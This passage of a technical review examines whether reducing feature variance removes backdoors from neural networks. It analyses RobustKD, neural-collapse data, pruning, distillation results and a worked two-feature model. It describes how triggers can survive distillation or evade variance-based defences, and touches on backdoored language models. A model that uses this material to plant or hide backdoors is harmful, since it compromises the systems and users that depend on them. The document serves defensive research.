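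If a backdoor links the trigger to a cluster of neurons, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues found, a few neurons should respond strongly and consistently to the trigger. Their variance should rise in a sample that mixes clean and triggered images, but they should vary less among triggered images alone. General disorder would mean more variation throughout the network, and perhaps on every kind of input. A general increase in variance therefore needs evidence beyond *Linkbreaker*, and the RobustKD paper's main evidence is its 100-image comparison.

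### NC1 in backdoored networks

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu and colleagues measured NC1 while training clean and backdoored networks. They expected a backdoor to disturb neural collapse because it treats the target class differently from the others. On CIFAR-10 they found no significant difference in NC1. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 and for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column is calculated from the poisoning procedure and assumes classes of equal size, which is a rough approximation for GTSRB.

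| Dataset | Poisoning rate | NC1 | Triggered share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.8917 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.9165 | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 0.8830 | 83% |
| GTSRB | 0% | 0.1567 | 0% |
| GTSRB | 5% | 1.3484 | 68% |
| GTSRB | 10% | 2.2541 | 81% |
| GTSRB | 20% | 5.0615 | 89% |

On CIFAR-100, NC1 was 3% higher than in the clean network at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 1% lower at 5%. Gu and colleagues describe the collapse as significantly weaker on both datasets, but these numbers support that only for GTSRB. The table has no error ranges, so differences of a few per cent could easily come from the random seed. The backdoor did affect the final layer of the CIFAR-100 networks, where the lengths of the weight vectors, one for each class, were almost six times as uneven at a poisoning rate of 5% as in the clean network.

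The rise on GTSRB is large, but the measurement mixes two groups of images in the target class. The researchers poison the data by adding the trigger to each image outside the target class with a fixed probability and moving the triggered images into the target class. They then define the class means and within-class variance over these altered classes. The variance of the target class therefore includes any gap between its original images and the triggered ones. With 100 equal classes, moving 1% of the images from each of the other 99 makes triggered images about half of the target class.

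D, the distance between the poisoned examples and the genuine members of the class, need not be large. Training teaches the network to give both groups the same label. If it continues long enough, the features of both may collapse onto one mean, as they do for ordinary examples. Gu and colleagues trained most of their networks for 350 epochs, although the training error reached zero after about 120. Such a collapse could therefore explain why NC1 hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

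A mixture with a constant gap cannot explain the trend on GTSRB. As the poisoning rate rises from 5% to 20%, the triggered share of the target class, p, rises from about 68% to 89%, so p(1 − p) falls from 0.22 to 0.10. The mixture's contribution should roughly halve, but NC1 nearly quadrupled. The gap may have widened as the poisoning rate rose, as it seemed to in Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plots.

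Other classes were also affected. Gu and colleagues measured how often a network's predicted class differed from the class with the nearest mean, and averaged this rate over the classes. On GTSRB it was 0 for the clean network and 0.168 at a poisoning rate of 20%. Each of the 43 classes can add at most 1/43, or 0.023, to this average, so at least eight classes must have had disagreements. Poisoning could cause them indirectly, by moving the mean of the target class to an unusual position. It also removes a fifth of the images from every other class. A control network trained without those images, and without any triggered ones, would show how much of the rise in NC1 comes from the loss of data.

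If the code followed the misprinted formula for NC1, a greater distance between the class means would also have raised the reported values.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* found that NC1 can also fall sharply. In a language model that reasons in hidden vectors, triggered representations became far more tightly clustered, and NC1 fell from 647,367 to 56.

### Low variance as a sign of the trigger

Aseervatham and colleagues use low pixel variance to locate a trigger, but identify poisoned classes by the influence of single pixels. They choose 20 suspicious images from a class, calculate how strongly each pixel affects the small network's tendency to predict that class, and select the pixel with the greatest average influence. They then compare that pixel's influence in the suspicious images with its influence in the class's images for which the network is least confident. If a Kolmogorov–Smirnov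 test, which compares two distributions, gives a p-value below 0.01, they treat the class as potentially poisoned.

The method uses variance only afterwards, when it keeps the pixels that are both influential and nearly constant across the suspicious images. It pastes the resulting pattern onto images from other classes to check that the network's prediction changes, then trains a detector to find every image with the pattern.

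A blended trigger leaves part of the original image visible. If it has an opacity of α, a pixel with value x becomes (1 − α)x + αc, where c is the trigger's fixed value at that position. The pixel's variance is then (1 − α)² times its original variance. An opaque trigger reduces the variance to zero, but one with 10% opacity leaves 81%. The table shows the remaining variance alongside the defence's F1 scores in finding poisoned images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that the defence flags).

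| Trigger opacity | Pixel variance left | F1, one target class: CIFAR-10 | F1, one target class: Tiny ImageNet | F1, all classes poisoned: CIFAR-10 | F1, all classes poisoned: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 93.6% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| 20% | 64% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 72.1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 81% | 93.3% | 83.1% | 56.2% | 0.0% |

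The scores fall as the trigger becomes fainter, as the variance calculation suggests they should. But a faint trigger is also harder for the small network to learn, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Over all 80 experiments, each with 10% of the training data poisoned, the average F1 was 78.7%, compared with 70.8% for AGPD, the best of three other methods. The method assumes that the trigger looks the same and stays in the same place. A pattern that changes from image to image would not produce constant pixels.

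One of the rivals provides more direct evidence about hidden features. SCAn tries to split each class into two groups by fitting a mixture of two bell curves to the network's activations. When the attacker poisoned a single class with an opaque trigger, SCAn reached an average F1 of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The genuine and triggered images of the target class must therefore have formed distinguishable groups in most of these networks. (SCAn found nothing when every class was poisoned with opaque triggers, which Aseervatham and colleagues associate with attacks on half of the classes or more.)

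This is compatible with the unchanged NC1 on CIFAR-10, because two very tight groups can be easy to tell apart even if the gap between them is small compared with the distance between class means.

### Which measure rises, and on which inputs

| Measure | Clean images only | Triggered images only | Clean and triggered images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across-input variance of a trigger-detecting neuron | No rise expected | No rise expected; may fall | Rises by about p(1 − p)D² |
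| Total variance of a fully collapsed last layer | No rise expected | Falls to zero | Falls slightly |
| Within-input variance | No rise expected | Can rise if a few values respond strongly | Average can rise |
| NC1, with images grouped by training label | No rise expected | Not defined, because there is only one class | Rose on GTSRB, but not clearly on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 |

The best-supported increase is in the top row, where a few neurons respond to the trigger and their variance rises when a sample contains images both with and without it. For clean images alone, "no rise expected" is a prediction from the mixture formula, and training on poisoned data could still change their features in some other way. The 100-image comparison by Chen and colleagues would be evidence of such a change if its images were clean. A decisive test would pass the same images, with and without the trigger,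 through several clean and several backdoored networks and report the variance for each of the four combinations. Li and colleagues plotted all four, but only for one neuron.

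## Why might reducing variance weaken a trigger, and why might it not?

The argument for reducing variance has four steps: a trigger works by moving an image's features a long way, a shift that large adds variance, a penalty on variance therefore shrinks the shift, and the smaller shift no longer moves the image into the target class. Any of these steps can fail, as a network with only two features can show.

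### A network with two features

Feature c separates two equally common classes. Its mean is −2 in images of the target class and +2 in images of the other class, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.5 within each class. Feature b detects the trigger. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on clean images, and the trigger adds 6 to its value. The network picks the target class when its score, b − c, is above zero. A typical image of the other class scores −2 without the trigger and 4 with it, so adding the trigger makes the network pick the target class.

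The table compares this network with four altered versions. Total variance is the variance of b plus the variance of c. The table gives it first for clean images, then for a sample in which 10% of the images from each class carry the trigger.

| Version | Total variance, clean images | Total variance, 10% triggered | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 7.50 | −2 | 4 |
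| Both features halved | 1.07 | 1.88 | −1 | 2 |
| Only c halved | 1.07 | 4.31 | −1 | 5 |
| Only b divided by four | 4.25 | 4.45 | −2 | −0.5 |
| b capped at 0.4 | 4.26 | 4.27 | −2 | −1.6 |

Halving both features removes three quarters of the variance, but the model still assigns the triggered image to the target class. Halving only c removes about as much variance from clean images as halving both, and it strengthens the attack because the weaker class signal does less to counteract the trigger. The two changes that stop the attack barely affect the variance on clean images.

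### How large is a large shift?

The trigger moves b by 6, but rescaling features can change that number, or any raw variance, without changing any predictions. The shift is 60 of b's clean standard deviations at any scale, so the first step of the argument only makes sense if "large" means large compared with the feature's normal spread.

Statistical theory supports that reading. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies triggers that add a fixed vector to the input or its features. It proves that, for bell-shaped clean data, a trigger of a given length works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least. If the clean data don't vary at all along some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger is enough. In a simulation with two features and a simple statistical classifier instead of a neural network, the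 classifier made the fewest errors on triggered inputs when the trigger pointed along the low-variance feature. That feature also didn't separate the classes, so the simulation doesn't show which property mattered.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached the same conclusion about direction for linear classifiers trained with a squared loss, and saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They also varied the strength of the trigger in the training data while keeping its strength at test time fixed. The attack success rate (ASR) rose at first, peaked and then fell. The two-feature network suggests why. If the training images had carried a trigger that added 60 to b, a weight of 0.1 on b would have been plenty to fit their false labels. A test image with the ordinary trigger would then gain only 0.6 and score −1.4. The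 poisoned training set would have had far more variance, and the backdoor would have been useless. (Wang and colleagues found that larger triggers work better, but they used the same trigger in training and testing.)

Both papers describe how a classifier learns from data that already have a given variance, which Flynn and colleagues measured in pixels. Neither paper tests what happens when a defender changes the features of a trained network. Still, they suggest that an attacker has good reason to use low-variance features, because a variance penalty has little variance to reduce there.

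### What clean images reveal

On clean images, c has a variance of 4.25 and b has a variance of 0.01, so 99.8% of a variance penalty comes from c, the feature the network needs. Suppose the defender lets the network rescale each feature and reduces the total variance by gradient descent, which changes each scale at every step in proportion to its effect on the penalty. With a step size of 0.01, c would shrink to a third of its size in 13 steps, while b would take about 5,500. If a classification loss kept c at its original size, the penalty would eventually make b small enough to stop the attack, but only because b varies slightly on clean images. A ReLU neuron that outputs exactly zero on every clean image has no variance to reduce, so the penalty would not change it.

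A backdoored network can contain neurons that respond to the trigger but are dormant on clean inputs. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) trained a face-recognition network to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. Some neurons in its last convolutional layer were active on faces with the sunglasses and dormant on other faces. They then removed neurons from that layer, starting with those least active on average on clean images, until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0%, and in a speech-recognition network it fell from 77% to 13%. This defence targets the neurons least active on clean data, whereas a variance penalty computed on the same data puts most of its pressure on the most active ones.

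Other measurements suggest that a backdoor can account for little of the variance. Flynn and colleagues calculated that the trigger direction contributed 0.46% of the variance of a linear classifier's score on two CIFAR-10 classes. In language models, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) attributes between 0.6% and 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer, to changes from backdoor fine-tuning. Its method could still isolate features related to the backdoor.

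This is a problem for RobustKD because Chen and colleagues compute its penalty on clean examples. They probably measure variance within each input, which changes the arithmetic but doesn't solve the problem. A clean image with c = 2 and b = 0 has a within-input variance of 1. The trigger would raise b to 6 and the variance to 4, but the penalty is computed only on the clean image, where it reduces variance by lowering c and raising b. Both changes move the score towards the target class.

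If 10% of the images in the sample instead carry the trigger, the mixture formula gives b a variance of 3.25, or 43% of the total, and gradient descent would reduce b to a third in 17 steps. However, a defender who has such images usually has them with their false labels. Feature b is the only one that predicts those labels, so removing it would raise the classification loss. The network could avoid this increase by halving b and doubling the weight on it, which would cut the variance of b by three quarters but leave the attack unchanged.

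### When a smaller shift is still enough

The final step of the argument depends on the size of the shift relative to the class signal. The attack on a typical image fails once the trigger adds less than 2 to the score, so b has to shrink to less than a third of its size while c stays the same. Shrinking both by the same factor never works because it can't change the sign of b − c.

A cap works because it affects clean and triggered images differently. A limit of 0.4 lies four standard deviations above the clean mean of b, so it affects only about 3 clean images in 100,000, but it removes almost all of the trigger's effect. Per-neuron clipping may not work as well in real networks. The cap also reduces the variance of b in the mixed sample from 3.25 to 0.02. Because the cap causes both this drop and the collapse in ASR, a researcher who measured only the variance and the ASR might wrongly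 conclude that the lower variance caused the lower ASR.

Reducing the noise around the class averages can even help the attacker. For a linear classifier, Flynn and colleagues give the ASR as

ASR = Φ((t − m)/σ)

where t is the amount the trigger adds to the score, m is the distance of a typical clean image from the boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the score, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the two-feature network m is 2 and σ is 0.51. A weaker trigger that added only 2.5 would have an ASR of 84%. If a defender halved the noise in both features but left the class averages and the trigger shift alone, the ASR would rise to 98%. With a trigger that added 1.5, the same change would lower it from 16% to 2.5%. Less noise makes the outcome more predictable, and whether that is good news depends on which side of the boundary the average triggered image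 falls.

### Backdoors that share neurons with normal features

So far we have assumed that b is a separate feature that does nothing on clean images. Defenders of a variance penalty could reply that real backdoors are often less separate, and that a penalty on clean images will affect a backdoor that uses the same neurons as the normal task.

There is evidence that clean and backdoor behaviour can share neurons. Liu and colleagues built an attack that deliberately concentrates both in the same neurons to defeat their own pruning defence. Sharing can also arise without any effort by the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) planted clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and then removed the least active neurons until accuracy had dropped by four points. The ASR did not change in three of the test settings, and the largest average drop in the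 others was 28 points, with a standard error of 27. The paper's explanation is that the backdoor relied on neurons that also processed clean inputs.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model with a backdoor that changed the sentiment of its answers. Structured pruning at 50% reduced the ASR from 46% to about 26%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing on MMLU gives 0.25, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by roughly 42%, about as much as the ASR (43%). In the same study, a backdoor that suppressed refusals was easier to prune without destroying the model's general ability.

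Sharing makes the backdoor visible on clean data but doesn't make it separable from the class signal. Suppose a single neuron computes n = b − c and carries all the information that matters. A variance penalty reaches this neuron, but halving n halves the class signal and the trigger shift together, and the triggered image still scores 2. Capping n doesn't help either, because clean images of the target class need n to be around +2, and any limit that leaves those images unchanged also leaves the triggered image above zero.

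The reply therefore needs an extra assumption, for example that the backdoor is more sensitive to changes in the weights than the normal task is. A penalty that forces the weights to change might then break the backdoor, while the clean labels help the network recover its accuracy.

### Relearning features, or forgetting the backdoor

Forcing a network to relearn its features weakens backdoors. At the low poisoning rates where plain fine-tuning mostly failed, Min and colleagues reduced the average ASR to about 15% by randomly resetting the final layer, freezing it and retraining the features behind it. The average was 52.60% when they trained the reset layer too, and it stayed at 90.91% when they retrained only the final layer. Freezing the reset layer still failed against one clean-label attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the ASR was 64.97%. Their final method, Feature Shift Tuning,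 trains the whole network but penalises the new final layer for resembling the old one, and it worked consistently with as few as 50 clean images. None of these methods penalises variance, so if a variance penalty lowers the ASR by forcing the features to change, other ways of changing them may work just as well.

An experiment on another kind of suppression shows how damage and retraining can work together. A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the skip connection in one critical layer, which they located using their own poisoned dataset. They tested removing the connection and fine-tuning that layer, separately and together. The table shows their results for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10.

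| Procedure | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.02% | 96.96% |
| Skip connection removed | 14.30% | 0.00% |
| Critical layer fine-tuned | 91.82% | 96.73% |
| Both | 89.08% | 0.31% |

The ASR of zero in the second row means little by itself, because the network barely beat random guessing among ten classes. The last two rows differ only in whether the researchers removed the connection, and removing it produced nearly all of the effect. This is good evidence that weakening an internal signal can contribute to a defence, but it isn't evidence about variance, because removing a connection changes far more than the spread of the features.

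In the same study, fine-tuning all the layers without suppression reduced the ASR of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 from 83.11% to 0.81%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Any penalty added to that procedure would have seemed to work, so a researcher could easily credit the penalty with an effect of the fine-tuning. Against BadNets, the same fine-tuning left the ASR at 96.31%.

Ordinary forgetting can produce these results. When a network trains on new data, it tends to lose behaviour that the new data don't require. In the two-feature network, training on clean images does almost nothing to keep the weight on b at 1. If fine-tuning reduced it to 0.3, the trigger would add only 1.8 to the score and the attack on a typical image would fail, with clean accuracy intact. A variance penalty can speed up forgetting simply by causing larger weight changes. So can a higher learning rate, more training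 steps or weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

Separating the two explanations would take at least three versions of the same fine-tuning run, with the same images, learning rate and number of steps. The first would have no penalty, the second would have the variance penalty, and the third would have a penalty that moves the features just as far from their original values but keeps their variance constant. If the second and third versions lowered the ASR equally, the disturbance to the features would be the likely cause. If only the second did, there would be much stronger evidence that reducing variance weakens the trigger. The comparison would need several random seeds, and all three networks should have similar clean accuracy.

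### A trigger is also a feature

A more general objection is that even a penalty that reaches the backdoor has to distinguish it from everything else the network has learned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions, because a trigger can look exactly like a natural feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other photographs then made the trained network more likely to classify them as cats. The altered training images were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged.

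Some triggers exist without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that a small picture of a tennis ball can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for the "deer" class on CIFAR-10.

In the two-feature network, b could instead be a tennis-ball detector. Suppose 10% of the images contain a ball, their labels are correct, and the ball adds 6 to b. The variance of b would again be 3.25, and the ball would have the same effect on the score as the trigger. A penalty that uses only these numbers would act the same way in both cases, so if it removes the backdoor, it would also remove a useful feature.

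Every defence therefore relies on some assumption about what makes a backdoor different. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four groups. The first assumes that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the features, the second that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, and the third that poisoned examples don't help the network on clean ones. The fourth assumes that natural features are common enough for the network to reach good accuracy without using features that appear in only a few examples. A general variance penalty relies on another assumption, that the backdoor accounts for more of the variance than the features the network needs.

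Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as how much the trained network's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. They estimated strength by training 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack set-ups. In seven of them, the estimates separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly. In the eighth, the measured strength was close to zero because subsets of half the training set already contained so many poisoned examples that one more changed nothing. Using subsets of 30% fixed this.

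After deleting the most suspicious examples and retraining, they obtained networks that classified between 83% and 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight set-ups. They also tested spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues' method of scoring examples by their contribution to the variance along the top principal direction. When 5% of the data was poisoned and falsely labelled, accuracy on triggered images after using this method was 13.6% in one set-up and 13.3% in another. High influence and high variance are different properties, and in these two set-ups influence was the better guide to which examples to delete.

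The indistinguishability argument is strongest when the defender has only the suspect training set. A defender who also has a trusted set of clean images can use it to learn that hats don't normally predict cats. The trusted set can't resolve the tennis-ball case, where the association is real. If it is small, it will also lack many rare but useful features, which will then look as dispensable as a dormant trigger detector.

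### The variance gap in adversarial examples

Related evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly, usually in a different way for each image, to make a network misclassify them. The attack works on networks without a backdoor. *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) compared the variance of a network's features on attacked images with the variance on clean ones. Accuracy on attacked images fell almost linearly as the gap between the two variances grew. Robustness therefore tracked the gap, and a network could have high variance on both kinds of image without having any gap.

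The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the points for each network differ in attack strength, and a stronger attack should both widen the gap and lower accuracy. Comparing networks at the same attack strength is more useful. In those comparisons, student networks trained with the researchers' method had smaller gaps and higher accuracy than those trained without it.

Their method trains the student to match the teacher's whole covariance matrix, not to minimise variance. For a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a standard attack from 54.49% to 56.94%. Another part of the method trains the student to directly reduce the gap between its statistics on attacked and clean images. Adding this part to the others raised accuracy by only 0.17 points under the same attack and 0.66 points under a stronger one, while clean accuracy rose by 1.12 points.

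The measure also transfers poorly to backdoors with a fixed trigger. In the two-feature network, b has a variance of 0.01 on clean images and the same variance on a set in which every image carries the trigger, because the trigger adds 6 to b in every case. The variance of c doesn't change either, so the gap is zero, although the attack succeeds on practically every image. Comparing the means would reveal the shift, but only to a defender who already had triggered images.

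## What happens when a student learns from variance-reduced features?

RobustKD is the most direct test of the variance hypothesis. Chen and colleagues reduced the variance of a backdoored teacher's features, trained a student on the result and tested whether the trigger still worked. They designed the method for someone who downloads a large network from a public site and wants a smaller version for a phone or similar device. This defender has some clean images but no access to the original training. Cleaning the teacher before distillation, or the student afterwards, would need a separate procedure, and they doubted that a teacher cleaned by existing methods would still produce an accurate student. They therefore designed RobustKD to remove the backdoor during distillation.

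### Which backdoors reach the student?

Distillation on clean images stops many backdoors without any extra defence. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted four common backdoors in ImageNet teachers, including the BadNets patch and a blended trigger, and distilled the teachers into smaller students. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 96% and 100% in the teachers but below 1% in every student. A student that sees only clean images can usually learn a backdoor only if it leaves some trace in what the teacher computes for those images. These four left little: the channels that contributed most to the attacks ranked in roughly the bottom fifth of all channels by their contribution on clean images. (The same paper presents a backdoor that does survive, because it uses patterns that clean images already contain.)

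Chen and colleagues therefore needed attacks that survive ordinary distillation, and tried three. They dropped the hidden trigger backdoor attack, which makes triggered images resemble the target class in feature space, because it gave students an ASR of at most 24%. They kept the latent backdoor attack (LBA) and CKD. CKD comes from *CheatKD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with RobustKD. The attacker optimises the CKD trigger while training the teacher, and the average ASR after distillation was 85.7%.

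This choice of attacks gives variance reduction a better chance than usual, because a backdoor that survives distillation probably leaves some trace on clean images that a penalty can reduce. It also means the researchers never tested the defence against BadNets, the only attack in their 100-image variance comparison that works purely by poisoning the data.

### How RobustKD changes the teacher's features

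The defender first passes clean images through the teacher and records the features F at each layer that the student will later imitate. At each of these layers, the defender adds a mask:

F′ = F + p·m

Here p contains one number for each value in the feature map, and m is a single number, the "mask threshold", which sets the mask's strength. The mask starts from the average features of several clean images. The defender then adjusts it to reduce the loss

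L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log B(F′)ᵢ + Var(F′)

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the modified features still lead to the right label. B(F′)ᵢ is the probability that the teacher's final layer gives class i from the modified features, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term is the variance of the modified features at the last of the chosen layers. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, 40 rounds of optimisation and m = 0.2.

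The student then learns from the modified features for 300 epochs. Its distillation loss is the distance between F′ and its own features, after a transformation that matches their dimensions. In the published equations, the variance penalty applies only to the teacher.

The abstract describes the method as reducing the variance "between the teacher model and the student model", but the equation contains only the teacher's features. The paper's conclusion also describes the method as reducing the variance of those features. A loss that matched the abstract would compare the two networks, which ordinary feature distillation already does.

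The equations add the cross-entropy and the variance without a weighting factor, so the strength of the penalty depends on the arbitrary scale of the teacher's features. The threshold m is also partly redundant, because only the product p·m affects the features. Doubling m and halving every value in p gives the same F′. If the defender optimises p freely, m only determines the starting point and speed of the optimisation.

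### What a shared mask can change

Chen and colleagues describe one mask for each layer and start it from an average over several images, which suggests that every image receives the same mask. If so, adding the mask to a layer cannot change that layer's across-input variance, within-class variance or NC1. The mask shifts a neuron's output by the same amount on every image, so the mean shifts equally and each output stays as far from the mean as before.

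Adding the mask can reduce within-input variance. For example, if two images both have the feature map (0, 0, 0, 8), their within-input variance is 12. Adding the mask (2, 2, 2, −6) turns both maps into (2, 2, 2, 2), which has zero variance. The mask removes a pattern that the images share, but it cannot remove the differences between images, so a trigger that adds 6 to a neuron's output still adds 6 after the mask is applied.

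In the two-feature network from the previous section, typical clean images score 2 if they belong to the target class and −2 if they don't, and a triggered image scores 4. A shared mask on the two features changes all three scores by the same amount. The mask would have to subtract more than 4 to bring the triggered image below zero, but typical clean images of the target class would then score below −2 and be misclassified.

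Masks at earlier layers can do more, because ReLUs follow them. A large negative value could keep a trigger-detecting neuron below zero, so that its ReLU outputs zero. But a penalty on within-input variance pushes in the other direction, as it did for the trigger detector in the two-feature network.

Even so, RobustKD could work, because the student imitates F′ only on clean images. Its response to the trigger depends on what it generalises from those images, so it could lose the backdoor even if the masked teacher keeps it. Checking this would require the masked teacher's ASR, but Chen and colleagues report only the student's.

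### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues compared RobustKD with an established feature-distillation method that includes no defence. They used CIFAR-100, GTSRB, ImageNet and Flower-17, a set of flower photographs in 17 classes. The table shows the results for CKD on CIFAR-100. WRN stands for wide residual network, and its two numbers give the depth and width.

| Teacher → student | Student's size relative to teacher | ASR, ordinary distillation | ASR, RobustKD | Accuracy, ordinary distillation | Accuracy, RobustKD |
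|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN 28-4 → WRN 16-2 | 11.9% | 90.17% | 4.32% | 78.23% | 74.57% |
| WRN 28-4 → ResNet 56 | 14.7% | 93.58% | 3.31% | 78.31% | 74.26% |
| WRN 28-4 → WRN 28-2 | 25.0% | 94.05% | 10.94% | 78.28% | 76.02% |
| WRN 28-4 → WRN 16-4 | 47.2% | 96.13% | 13.32% | 79.44% | 78.36% |
| Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 14.6% | 92.38% | 8.46% | 83.42% | 81.63% |
| Pyramid-200 → WRN 28-4 | 21.9% | 95.68% | 10.54% | 83.47% | 81.42% |

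RobustKD greatly reduced the ASR for every pair. It did even better against LBA, with an ASR between 0.72% and 7.15% for the same six pairs. The researchers state that RobustKD brought the ASR below 10% in all cases, but the table contains three exceptions.

With the WRN 28-4 teacher, the two larger students kept more of the backdoor and lost less accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher ASR to these students' similarity to the teacher, which they say lets the students learn more from it. Because these students are also larger, size could explain the higher ASR just as well.

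The main results cover 24 combinations of dataset, network pair and attack, excluding the two network pairs with similar architectures. On average, the ASR was 78.0% after ordinary distillation and 5.8% after RobustKD, with accuracy 2.5 percentage points lower. The largest loss of accuracy was 6.05 points on Flower-17, or about ten of the 170 test images. The headline average ASR reduction of 85% seems to be measured against the teachers, whose average ASR was 91.0%. About 13 points of that reduction come from ordinary distillation.

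Some baseline numbers differ between two of the paper's tables. For CKD with WRN 28-4 and WRN 16-2, the ASR after ordinary distillation is 96.14% in one table and 90.17% in the other. For LBA, the two values are 74.52% and 80.46%. Separate training runs could differ this much, but the researchers report averages over several runs without saying how many or how widely they varied. On GTSRB, one table gives six of the eight students from ordinary distillation an accuracy of exactly 100.00%, although their teachers reached only 98.57% and 99.27%. The other table gives between 97% and 98.4% for the same combinations. The discrepancies are small compared with the fall in ASR, but they affect how much accuracy RobustKD appears to lose. If the lower baseline accuracies are right, it lost almost none on GTSRB.

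The experiments also lack a clean network for comparison. Both attacks optimise their triggers, and an optimised pattern can mislead a network that has no backdoor. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) tested the trigger of an earlier distillation attack, ADBA, on clean CIFAR-10 networks and found an ASR of 94.41% in the teacher and about 95% or 96% in three students. But on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, ADBA's triggers had almost no effect on clean networks. The CKD and LBA triggers can't mislead every network as often as ADBA's did on CIFAR-10, or they would have misled the RobustKD students too. Even so, Wang and Zhao's own, much weaker triggers had an ASR of about 3% to 13% in clean CIFAR-10 students. An ASR of 4.32% after RobustKD could therefore mean that a little of the backdoor remains or that none does.

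### Which part of the method does the work?

Chen and colleagues tested the two terms of the loss separately on CIFAR-100 to distinguish the effect of the variance penalty from that of the correct labels.

| Loss used to train the mask | Effect on the backdoor | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | Strong; only 2% of the backdoor left in the best case | About the same as with both terms, or slightly lower |
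| Variance only | Stronger than with cross-entropy only or with both terms | Typically about 6% lower, at worst 8% |
| Both | Weaker than with variance only | Best preserved |

The cross-entropy result matters most for the hypothesis because a mask trained without any variance penalty still removed most of the backdoor, and in the best case nearly all of it. Much of RobustKD's success may therefore have nothing to do with variance. The mask could still have lowered the variance as a side effect, but the researchers don't report feature variance after the defence for any of the three versions, or whether the students' features have lower variance than those of ordinary students. The experiments show that training with a variance penalty can produce students with a low ASR, but they don't establish whether the variance fell, or by how much.

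The variance term seems to help suppress the backdoor, since the backdoor was weakest when the researchers used that term alone. But this version also reduced accuracy the most, and a student that learns less from its teacher tends to learn less of the backdoor too. Wang and Zhao demonstrated this with their own attack by varying how much the student relied on the teacher's probabilities rather than the true labels. With a weight of 0.9 on the teacher, the student's ASR was 99.49% and its accuracy 88.07%. Reducing the weight to 0.1, without penalising variance, lowered the ASR to 18.51% and raised accuracy to 90.11%.

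A mask that makes the teacher's features harder to imitate, or less useful, could have the same effect in RobustKD. This would also explain why the students that kept the most accuracy with the WRN 28-4 teacher kept the most of the CKD backdoor. Ordinary distillation could test this explanation, with the weight on the teacher reduced to give the same clean accuracy as RobustKD. The constant-variance control from the previous section would also help, with a mask in place of the penalty.

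Masking worked reliably only when Chen and colleagues applied it to all the distillation layers. When they masked only the last one, about 69% of the backdoor remained in the WRN 16-4 student, and even the best setting left about 20%. Masking the last two layers helped, but at least 40% of the CKD backdoor still remained in the WRN 16-4 student.

A simple version of the hypothesis does not easily explain this, because the loss measures variance at the last layer. A penalty applied directly to that layer should have reduced its variance, yet most of the backdoor could still reach the student. One reason may be that a shared mask, by its arithmetic, leaves the trigger shift at a single layer unchanged. The student also still imitates the unmodified features of the earlier layers, which may carry the backdoor. The hypothesis could still hold if variance has to fall throughout the network. Testing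 that would require measuring the variance at each layer before and after the mask is applied.

Chen and colleagues also tried a different formula for the mask:

F′ = (1 − m)F + p·m

With m = 0.2, the alternative formula shrinks every difference between two images to 80% of its size, which reduces across-input variance to 64% of its original value. F + p·m can't reduce this variance if the mask is shared, yet it gave better combined results for defence and accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the alternative formula shrinks the class signal and the trigger shift together, as halving both features did in the two-feature network.

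The researchers offer some indirect evidence that variance matters. The defence became weaker as they increased m, which they explain by saying that a larger mask makes the features larger and so raises their variance. The starting mask would have this effect. A feature map equal to the average map would grow by 20% at m = 0.2 and by 60% at m = 0.6, and its within-input variance would rise by 44% and 156%. The optimisation is then supposed to reduce the variance, but only measuring the final variance could show whether it did so less successfully for larger m.

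### An attack trained for low variance

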